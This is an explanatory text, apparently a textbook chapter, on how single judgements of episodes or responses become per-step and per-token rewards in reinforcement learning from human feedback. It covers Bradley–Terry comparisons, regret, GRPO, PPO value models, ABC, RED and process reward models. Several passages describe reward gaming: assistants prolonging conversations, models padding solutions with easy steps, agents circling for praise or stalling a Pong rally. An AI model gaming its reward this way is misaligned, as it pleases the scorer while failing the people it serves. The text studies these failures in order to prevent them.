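A reward model can learn a reward for each turn from a single score for 20 turns if the person's judgement depends on the sum of those rewards. The least-squares methods described earlier make this assumption about scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied it to comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and most later work on learning rewards from preferences uses their formula.

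### From comparisons to step rewards

In their experiments, a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. She could also call them equal or say that she couldn't compare them. A neural network r̂ gave a reward to every step, and the sum for each clip took the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}}$$

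Here o is what the agent observes and a is its action. If the person picks clip 2, training pushes up the reward of every step in clip 2 and pushes down the reward of every step in clip 1, all equally. One comparison can't show which steps made the clip better, but over many comparisons, the steps that appear mainly in preferred clips end up with higher rewards. The formula has no discounting, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when in a clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

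The agent trained on the predicted rewards while people kept supplying new comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the tasks' own rewards. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. But each result with human feedback on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the backflips.

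The clips lasted only one or two seconds. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, which gives the person more context, but the comparison reveals less about each step. Christiano and colleagues found the same trade-off in clip length, with longer clips helping more per clip but less per frame. Single frames worked much worse than clips for the same number of comparisons.

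### What comparisons leave open

Suppose the support company asks reviewers to compare pairs of 20-turn conversations. These two reward models fit their choices equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a sound turn | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the wrong advice | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Sum for 20 sound turns | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sum for 19 sound turns and the wrong advice | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Sum for 29 sound turns and the wrong advice | −0.6 | 2.4 |

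Both models score the flawless 20-turn conversation 0.6 higher than the flawed one, so both predict that reviewers prefer it 65 per cent of the time. More comparisons of 20-turn conversations would never distinguish the models. But Model B scores a 30-turn conversation with the wrong advice above a flawless 20-turn one, so an assistant trained on it could learn to prolong its conversations.

Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards so that they averaged zero, which would make A and B identical. They also removed episodes of varying length, but for a different reason. If an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the ending gives the agent a hint about the task. The support company can't make all its conversations the same length, but it could determine the constant by asking reviewers to compare short conversations with long ones. Comparisons, like scores, still can't separate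 two faults that always occur together.

### Is a judgement really a sum?

Lin and colleagues write that in most cases an episode's reward is the sum of its step rewards. That holds in their simulated tasks, but people don't remember experiences that way. In an experiment published in 1993 by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, participants held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial.

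If people added up the pain of each moment, the extra half-minute could only have made the trial worse. Psychologists explain the choice by the peak–end rule, which is that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. The experiment was about pain, not conversation quality, but if customers judge chats similarly, a reward model that sums step rewards will overvalue a warm goodbye.

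One remedy is to give the reward model a memory and let some steps count for more than others. In *multiple instance learning*, a learner gets a label for a bag of items but none for the items themselves. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) applies this to trajectories, with the steps as items, and lets rewards depend on what happened before. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain sum with a weighted one, which *PEARL* (2023), a paper on robot manipulation, writes out as

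$$\text{score of a segment} = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ at step t depends on everything up to that step, while the weight w depends on the whole segment. Suppose each of the 19 sound turns has a reward of 0.1 and the wrong advice in turn 3 has a reward of −1. The plain sum is +0.9, so the sound turns outweigh the mistake. With a weight of 0.6 on turn 3 and the other 0.4 shared equally among the remaining turns, the score is −0.56. The weights could instead favour the last turn if people judge that way.

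*Preference Transformer* learned such rewards from real human preferences and used them to train agents on navigation, walking and manipulation tasks. But the extra freedom has two drawbacks for credit assignment. The weights aren't known until the segment is over, and a more flexible model can fit the same few judgements in more ways, so it may correctly predict that people dislike a conversation but attribute the dislike to the wrong turn.

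### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare *regret* instead of reward. Regret here means how much worse the agent's decisions were than the best possible ones. The formula stays the same, except that the sum of optimal advantages replaces the sum of rewards. An optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other.

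In a maze where the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out, one clip shows two steps towards the exit and another shows two steps away from it. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will prefer each clip half the time. Steps towards the exit have no regret. Each step away adds 2 to the regret, one for the step itself and one for walking back, so the second clip has a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time, which seems much more realistic.

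*Models of human preference* compared the regret model with summed reward on human preferences collected in a task without randomness, and the regret model fitted them better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) adds that regret can identify the underlying reward in cases where summed reward can't.

The summed-reward and regret models differ less for whole episodes. If chance plays no part, the regret of a complete episode is the best possible return from its starting state minus the actual return, so both models rank episodes with the same start in the same order. The rankings can differ when the starts differ. Suppose an assistant gets a rating of 0.5 from a furious customer, which is the best possible, and 0.7 from an easy customer, where 0.9 was possible. The second conversation ranks higher by summed reward but lower by regret. An experienced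 reviewer might well agree with the regret ranking, but a customer who has seen only her own chat can't tell what was possible in someone else's.

Regret also takes a lot of computation, because every change to the reward model changes which decisions are best. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler, and that the usual method for language models can be derived from either view. The two views are equivalent when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Each answer is a single action and the best possible score is the same for both, so the answer with more reward has less regret by the same amount.

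If people do judge by regret, a model trained with the usual formula learns optimal advantages, which are then used as rewards. With a perfect fit, this would do no harm, since the best policy would collect zero at every step and any other would collect less. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove more generally, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that using the advantages of any fixed policy as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original rewards. Using action values instead can lead to a worse policy. But comparisons of equally long clips can't determine a constant added to every step's reward, as in the table above. If every learned advantage is 0.1 too high, the best action earns 0.1 instead of zero, and the agent can collect more reward by making the episode longer.

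### What one label per episode can teach

Several theoretical papers calculate how much an agent can learn from one label per episode. Efroni and colleagues do this for labels that are sums of step rewards. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the regret of their practical algorithm, now in the sense of total return lost while learning, grows at most like

$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$$

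when there are at least as many state–action pairs as steps, leaving out logarithms and constants. Halving the average loss per episode therefore takes four times as many episodes. The agent must also know which states and actions each episode contained. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, show that without this record, regret has to grow exponentially with the length of the episode. A company that kept its ratings but deleted its transcripts would be in that position.

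Often people give only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the chance of a thumbs up depends on a weighted sum z of known features of the whole trajectory:

$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A feature need not be a sum over steps, so it could be "the agent took the right key and then chose the right door". The agent has to learn the weights. Its regret again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but computing the policy the algorithm calls for may take impractically long. A version that runs faster requires features that add up over steps and a guarantee that the agent can explore all of them. With this version, the agent's regret grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3.

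Even when the features add up, the best action can depend on the past, because the agent wants a thumbs up and not a high z. Suppose one step remains, and the agent can either play safe and leave z unchanged or gamble on an even chance of gaining or losing 3:

| z so far | Chance of thumbs up if it plays safe | Chance if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 25% |
| +3 | 95% | 75% |

An agent should gamble only when it has done badly so far. A support assistant trained this way might take risks in conversations that are already going badly. The theory also assumes one fixed set of weights, whereas customers differ in what they care about and change their minds.

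### Would it help to label parts of an episode?

A reviewer could divide a conversation into segments and label each one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that the effect on learning speed depends on the kind of label.

For thumbs up or down, it can help enormously. Their bound on regret contains the factor

$$e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}$$

where m is the number of segments and r_max is the largest possible step reward. With 100 steps and rewards of up to 0.5, the factor is about 72 billion for one label per episode, 148 for five labels and 3.5 for 20. Du and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid nearly this dependence in the worst case.

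The reason is that the probability of a thumbs up levels off near 100 per cent as the total reward grows. If a good episode has a total reward of 10 and a slightly worse one has 9, both get a thumbs up more than 99.98 per cent of the time, so the labels hardly distinguish them. If each episode is split into ten segments, the typical reward per segment is 1 for the better episode and 0.9 for the other, and the probabilities are 73 and 71 per cent, a small difference but one that is much easier to detect.

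More segments barely help when numerical labels report the sum of rewards. The agent gets more labels, but each covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel out when the agent estimates an episode's total return. In small simulations, regret fell rapidly with the number of segments for binary labels but stayed almost the same for sums. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) finds the same contrast in tasks where rewards depend on features, so the agent doesn't have to learn about every state separately. For binary labels, the paper's bound is lowest when all segments are equally long, though this may result from the proof technique.

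The result for sums relies on Du and colleagues' assumption that each step adds its own independent error, which makes the label for a long segment noisier than the label for a short one. But a human rating may be off by about as much whether it covers one turn or 20. Twenty separate ratings would then add up to a noisier total than a single overall rating, though they would give far more information about which turn was wrong. It is also unclear whether people can judge a segment by itself. A reviewer who has just read the wrong advice may mark down the polite turns that follow.

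### Are step labels worth the effort?

Jia and colleagues argue that outcome labels need not be much worse than step labels. A company with a fixed collection of old episodes and their total rewards can fit step rewards to half of the episodes by least squares, use the fit to estimate step rewards for the other half, and then run any algorithm that learns from step rewards. This can fail when a new policy combines steps in ways that are rare in the old data, because errors in the fitted rewards then no longer cancel out.

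Suppose the old assistant chose evenly between two possible answers at each of 20 turns, and the new one picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time. Each better answer is then 1.8 times as common as before. A conversation with the better answer at all 20 turns is 1.8 to the power 20, or about 127,000, times as common. Many earlier analyses depended on that second number. Jia and colleagues prove that the first is enough, provided the state doesn't record the earlier choices. With n old episodes, the error in the estimated return of a new policy is at most about

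$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here C is the largest such ratio for a single state and action, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

The proof uses the fact that many different episodes pass through the same state. Suppose the fitted rewards are too high before that state and too low after it. In a single episode, the two errors may cancel. But if what follows the state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, every beginning can occur with every ending. The errors can cancel in all these combinations only if they are nearly the same for every beginning and nearly the same for every ending. The fitted rewards will then also add up to nearly the right total for a new policy that combines the beginnings and endings differently.

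This argument fails for transcripts, because a transcript records everything that came before, so two conversations with different beginnings never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for language models that choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the ratio for single steps becomes the ratio for whole trajectories. In the support example, C would be 127,000 instead of 1.8. The theorem's guarantee is then very weak, although the assistant may still learn well in practice if its reward model generalises between similar conversations.

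The theorem also assumes that the scores contain no noise and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Jia and colleagues extend it to comparisons, but the bound then includes a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for V = 1 and 110,000 for V = 5. As with thumbs up and down, people's choices between a very good and a very bad episode are so predictable that they reveal little about the size of the difference.

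Even when the theorem applies, learning from outcome labels can require many more episodes. Jia and colleagues call the two kinds of supervision equivalent up to polynomial factors of the episode's length, H. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that learning from one label per episode needs H times as many episodes in the worst case as learning from step rewards. In that case, with 20 turns per conversation, the company would need about 20 times as many conversations to reach the same accuracy, ignoring constants and logarithms.

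This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that extra sum labels hardly help. The results differ at least partly because of their assumptions about noise. With an independent error at each step, the typical error of the total grows only with the square root of H. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H that is right on average, so its error can grow in proportion to H. Neither assumption covers labels that are wrong on average, such as those from customers who rate the wrong advice 0.9 because the bill hasn't arrived yet.

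Ren and Xie also show that when a task of H steps succeeds only if every step does, any method may need on the order of 2 to the power H old episodes. Similarly, a random setting of a combination lock with 20 switches opens it about once in a million attempts, and a failure doesn't reveal which switch was wrong. The support company's problem is easier if its assistant is already competent. If each turn in a 20-turn conversation is right 97 per cent of the time, 54 per cent of conversations have no mistakes, so there are plenty of successes to compare with the failures.

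Learning from outcomes alone can be harder when an agent has to collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can learn efficiently from outcomes while exploring, but it also constructs two-step tasks in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. The same tasks are easy with a reward for each step. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely. If the model is wrong about behaviour the agent hasn't tried, the agent may keep collecting episodes that never reveal the error.

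Christiano and colleagues had seen a practical version of this problem in the Atari game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally endlessly. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

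## How is one judgement of a response spread over its words and steps?

RLHF often treats a response as a single action, but a language model writes it one token at a time, and training has to change the probabilities of those tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes each response as an episode. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which GPT-2, a small early model, chooses from a vocabulary of 50,257. The reward is zero until the model ends the response, when the reward model scores it. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model applies at each token, but it doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered the score.

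Spreading one judgement over a response's words and steps is easier than dividing credit across a whole support conversation, because no one else acts between one token and the next. A company with a reward model can also score thousands of new responses without asking anyone. But a single response to a hard competition mathematics problem can run to more than 30,000 tokens, according to Zhang.

### A value model or a group average?

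PPO trains a second network, the *value model*, to predict the final score from every point in the response. Generalized advantage estimation then turns changes in the prediction into an advantage for each token. If the prediction drops when the assistant writes that cancelling is "free", that word gets a negative advantage. But the value model takes up extra memory, and it has to learn a prediction for every token from one score at the end.

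*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no value model. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Every token in the response gets the same advantage. Suppose the assistant writes four answers to the customer's question about cancelling, and they earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four gives advantages of ±0.87.

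In the second answer, the greeting gets −1, just like the word "free". Over many groups, this undeserved penalty cancels out. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which the rewards vary little.

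Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that the group mean estimates the value at the start of the response and becomes less accurate for later tokens. This makes the updates noisier but doesn't by itself bias them, because the value at the start doesn't depend on which token the model picks later.

Response length can introduce another bias. Many implementations average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens.

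### Why λ matters in long responses

PPO can fail badly in long mathematical reasoning, even though its value model should give it an advantage over GRPO. One reason is that generalized advantage estimation gives a prediction error less weight the further it is from the token being credited. With λ = 0.95, a common default, the error at the end of a 1,000-token response has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹⁹, or about 10⁻²², at the first token.

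An accurate value model would make up for this, but PPO normally trains the value model on targets that use the same λ. Its predictions early in the response therefore move towards neighbouring predictions and hardly at all towards the actual score.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a second problem. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.) Developers often start the value model as a copy of the reward model, since both read text and output a number. But a reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give early fragments lower scores. The copied model's predictions therefore rise as the response grows, and each rise counts as a positive prediction error, which inflates the advantages of the early tokens. In the paper's experiments, responses became much shorter soon after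 training began, and accuracy fell.

Their remedy, *value-calibrated PPO*, first trains the value model on responses from a frozen policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the value model, so that it learns directly from the final rewards, and a λ below 1 for the policy. The policy can use a smaller λ because an accurate value model places the error close to the token that caused it. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy was 41.9 per cent with a policy λ of 0.99 and 29.4 per cent with a policy λ of 1.

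Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a λ that depends on the response's length l:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With their α of 0.05, λ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. In long responses, the final error reaches the first token with a weight of about two billionths, which is far more than 10⁻²² but still almost zero. Even with this change, PPO therefore depends on the value model to carry information over long distances.

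Both teams worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and trained the same 32-billion-parameter model. Their AIME results, in per cent, were:

| | Plain PPO | GRPO | Repaired PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-calibrated PPO | 5.6 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| VAPO | 5 | 47 | 60 |

One reward for the whole response did far better than PPO with a poor value model, and somewhat worse than PPO with a good one. The second row exaggerates the benefit of finer credit, because the GRPO figure comes from a model that another company, DeepSeek, trained on its own data, and because *VAPO* made seven changes to PPO, some of them unrelated to credit assignment. Removing only the length-dependent λ lowered *VAPO*'s score from 60 to 45, and removing only the initial training of the value model lowered it to 11.

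Value-calibrated PPO also did not beat GRPO on every task. With a longer response limit, it scored 48.8 per cent on AIME, compared with 38.9 for GRPO. On a set of difficult science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead, with 49.4 per cent to 48.8.

Parthasarathi and colleagues tried to give GRPO the benefit of traces without adding a value model. Their method, GRPO-λ, replaces every prediction error with the group advantage and adds a fading trace of earlier tokens. Because the group advantage is the same at every token, the trace only makes a token's weight depend on its position. With λ = 0.99, the first of 1,000 tokens gets about 100 times the weight of the last, before PPO-style limits on update size.

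GRPO-λ raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks from 42.9 to 45.1 per cent, though it made training less stable. A variant that instead gives more weight to later tokens did about as well in tests on smaller models. Parthasarathi and colleagues see this as a promising sign for other weighting schemes. The result also suggests that the gains don't come from identifying the tokens that mattered.

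In all this work, a program could check the answers. Training on human preferences has no such check, but it does have a reward model, and two methods use the model's internals to divide its score across the response.

### Sharing out the reward model's score

*Attention Based Credit* (ABC), the method of Chan and colleagues, divides the score according to attention. In a transformer, each token's internal representation draws on those of other tokens, and attention weights determine how much it draws on each. The weights are positive and add up to 1. ABC takes the weights from the reward model's last layer, at the position where the model produces its score. It averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them so that the tokens of the response add up to 1. Each token's reward is then its weight times the score:

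$$\tilde r_t = \alpha_t \, r_{\text{final}}$$

This costs almost nothing, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

RED, short for reward redistribution, uses changes in the score instead. The reward model has an output layer that turns its representation of the last token into a score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply that layer at every token, which gives a score for each fragment of the response. A token's reward is the difference it makes:

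$$\tilde r_t = R(\text{prompt}, y_{\le t}) - R(\text{prompt}, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here y with the subscript ≤ t means the response up to token t. RUDDER uses the same idea, but trains a network to predict the return from unfinished episodes. Zhang describes RED as training a small extra model on the reward model's internal states, but Li and colleagues say it requires no additional training.

Suppose the assistant writes "Yes, you can cancel for free." and the reward model, trained by people who know the contract terms, gives it −0.5. It gives the prompt without any response 0.1. Treating each phrase as one token, the rewards might be:

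| | Yes, | you can cancel | for free | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ABC reward | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Score so far | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| RED reward | 0.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

Under ABC, every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, whereas RED can reward one phrase and penalize the next. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of ABC. If the same advice appeared in a long and otherwise excellent response with a score of +2, ABC would give "for free" a positive reward, and a large one if its attention weight were high.

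Neither method changes which policy is best. Chan and colleagues prove this for ABC by treating it as potential-based shaping, but an ordinary shaping potential depends only on the current state, and theirs depends on how the response ends. A simpler argument is that ABC's rewards add up to the original score for every response, as in RUDDER. RED's rewards add up to the original score minus the score for the prompt alone, in this case −0.6, which is the same for every response to that prompt.

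Li and colleagues also show that shaping leaves the true advantages unchanged, so RED can help only by improving PPO's estimates of them. If RED's value model starts at zero, its first policy update is the same as that of plain PPO with a value model copied from the reward model. Yuan and colleagues blame this copying for the collapse in long mathematical reasoning, but it may do less harm in a summary of a few dozen tokens.

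### What the redistributions gain

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with standard RLHF and with a version that gives every token an equal share of the score. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | Standard RLHF | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Single-reply dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

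On the film reviews, ABC reached standard RLHF's best result in fewer than half the steps. On the summaries, the margins of error overlap, so the whole-response reward did about as well. On dialogue, splitting the reward equally among tokens achieved most of ABC's gain without any information about which tokens mattered.

Equal shares can help because they bring some reward closer to every token. With λ = 0.95 and a value model that still predicts zero everywhere, only 0.05 per cent of a reward at the end reaches the first of 150 tokens. Spreading the reward evenly raises this to 13 per cent. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, standard RLHF often became unstable, while equal shares and ABC remained stable.

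Li and colleagues compared RED with ABC and ordinary PPO, using three base models. These are the average rewards, which are comparable only within a row:

| Task and base model | PPO | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, LLaMA | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Question answering, LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Question answering, Qwen 2.5 | 4.16 | – | 4.50 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
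| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 |

RED had the highest reward in every row of the table, and ABC did worse than ordinary PPO wherever the researchers tested it. Li and colleagues suggest that attention doesn't fully explain the reward model's score. A high attention weight shows that the model used a token, but not whether the token raised or lowered the score.

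A higher reward did not always mean better responses. With LLaMA 3, GPT-4 preferred RED's summaries to the starting model's 78.5 per cent of the time, and preferred ordinary PPO's 79 per cent of the time. In another experiment, with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm, adding RED to one algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44 to 37 per cent.

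People did not judge the results in either paper. Chan and colleagues reported that an automated judge chose ABC's dialogue responses over standard RLHF's 69 per cent of the time, but they did not report the same test for equal shares. In RED's question-answering task, even the rankings used to train the reward model came from GPT-4. The evidence that these methods improve responses by human standards is therefore indirect.

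### Can a reward model score half a response?

RED relies on scores for fragments, but its reward model is trained only on complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained this way can give fragments arbitrary scores. The training loss includes only the scores of complete responses, so a model that gives every fragment zero and every complete response the correct score fits the data perfectly. With such a model, RED would put almost the entire reward on the last token, as standard RLHF does.

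Real networks use the same weights for fragments and complete responses, so their fragment scores need not be that uninformative, but the measurements disagree. *TreeBoN* (2024) found barely any correlation between fragment scores and full-response scores, and the scores fluctuated rapidly from token to token. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used 50 prompts and split the text differently, found a correlation that rose steadily as the fragments grew. Some of that rise is inevitable, since a nearly complete response is almost the same text as the complete one, and RED also needs good scores early in the response.

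Inaccurate token rewards do limited damage because their errors cancel over the whole response. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to each token's reward and correcting the total at the end. RED still did better than standard RLHF, even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between token rewards. Consistently low scores for early tokens could do more damage, because they don't average out over many responses as random noise does.

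The obvious remedy is to train the reward model on fragments too. Rashid and colleagues give each fragment the label of the response it came from. If people preferred response A to response B, the first ten tokens of A count as better than the first ten of B. With enough data, a fragment's score reflects how likely it is to lead to the preferred response.

They tested this in text generation, where the reward model helps choose each token and the language model needs no further training. On Reddit summaries, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 2.06 when both systems always picked the highest-scoring token. They did not test the new reward model in RLHF training.

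This remedy also has weaknesses. Most datasets contain only one or a few continuations of any given fragment, so an excellent opening gets a poor label if the only recorded response that begins with it ends badly. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proves that a fragment that could lead to the best response may therefore get a lower score than one that couldn't. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) finds that training a reward model only to score fragments consistently with full responses can make it worse at capturing meaning, and adds a second reward model, trained on full responses, to counter this.

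### Scoring the steps of a solution

Fragments of a response are easier to judge if they end where a step of reasoning ends. *Outcome supervision* labels only the final answer, while *process supervision* labels each step. A model that learns to predict step labels is a *process reward model*.

In early work, people labelled the steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared outcome supervision with step-level supervision on school mathematics problems. They found that outcome supervision led to about as many correct final answers with less labelling, but that models needed step-level feedback, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right as well. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected about 800,000 human step labels on harder problems and used them to train a process reward model. It picked correct solutions from a large set of candidates more reliably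 than a reward model trained on outcomes, but they did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Because human step labels are expensive, later methods label steps automatically. According to Zhang, Math-Shepherd (2024) has a language model continue a solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. OmegaPRM (2024) reduces the computation needed for the search with a divide-and-conquer strategy.

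If six of eight continuations succeed after step 2 but only two of eight succeed after step 3, step 3 is probably where the solution went wrong. But the labels measure the chance of success, which isn't quite the same as correctness. A wrong step can get a good label if the model usually corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can get a bad one if the model can't finish the argument.

VinePPO (2025) uses such continuations directly in training. It replaces PPO's value model with the average result of K continuations from each point:

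$$V(\text{solution so far}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

In the example, the value falls from 0.75 to 0.25 at step 3, which gives a prediction error of −0.5. This method has no value model, so it avoids the problems of a poor starting point and faded targets. But its estimates are noisy. With eight continuations, the estimate of a true value of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.18. The estimates also take a lot of computation, because with ten steps and eight continuations from each, the model has to write 80 extra endings for every solution. Zhang reports that VinePPO improved on PPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

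In principle, the support company could do the same with the assistant's message at turn 3. It could cut the message after each sentence, generate several endings and have the reward model score each completed message. Unlike RED, this would not need scores for unfinished messages. But no program can check the answers, so any error in the reward model would carry over into the estimates.

### How models can game step scores

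Step scores give a model more chances to earn reward without solving the problem. The step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If easy steps have positive scores, a longer solution can earn more. Knox and Stone's agents similarly collected praise by circling instead of reaching the goal.

PURE (2025), another method in Zhang's survey, replaces the sum with the minimum, so that the worst remaining step determines the value of a state:

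$$V(s_t) = \mathrm{E}\big[\min_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\big]$$

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Adding ten trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum from 2 to 11, but the minimum stays at 0.2. The model can improve the minimum only by fixing the bad step or leaving it out. This makes padding useless, but one mistaken low score from the process reward model can sharply reduce the credit for an otherwise good solution. And since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, the model may learn to write too few steps.

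Another solution is to reward each step by how much it changes the score. If a process reward model estimates the chance of success, a trivial step leaves that estimate unchanged and earns nothing. The change in the estimate is the step's advantage, which Jia and colleagues found to be a safer step reward than the action value.

### When one score is enough

Whole-response rewards work as well as they do partly because training uses so many responses that much of the undeserved credit within each one averages out. *VAPO* sampled 8,192 responses at a time, 16 for each of 512 problems. At 200 ratings a month, the support company would need more than three years to collect that many ratings from customers. Zhang adds that a typical reasoning response contains few critical decisions for its length.

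A reward model makes similar numbers possible for human preferences. For single responses, its accuracy may therefore matter more than how training divides its score. Suppose the reward model learned from customers who rated the wrong advice 0.9 because the bill had not yet arrived. It would give "you can cancel for free" a high score. ABC or RED could then give those words extra reward, and the assistant would learn the mistake faster. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient training could make a model overfit to its reward model's flaws, although they did not see ABC make this worse in their experiments.

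## What happens when one judgement covers a long conversation or agent task?

Within a single response, the language model writes everything between the prompt and the score. In a support conversation, the customer writes half the messages. A similar problem arises when a language model works as an agent with tools. At each turn it writes a command, a program such as a web browser carries it out, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next. The judgement still comes at the end, and it may cover a great deal of work. Zhang gives these typical lengths:

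| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chores in a simulated household (ALFWorld) or purchases on a simulated shopping site (WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Tasks on realistic websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Companies already give agents work of this length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight.

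### Why many turns are harder than one long response

Length accounts for part of the difficulty, but it is hard to say how much. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single response. Later in the same survey, Zhang cautions that no fixed factor holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

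Events between turns cause separate problems. A web page may change, a tool may time out, and a customer may answer the same question differently on another day. VinePPO scores a step in a mathematical solution by going back to that step and generating several new endings, but an agent that has sent an email can't go back to the moment before it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* concludes that irreversible actions, random feedback and long tasks together make both repeated continuations and human step labels infeasible at scale.

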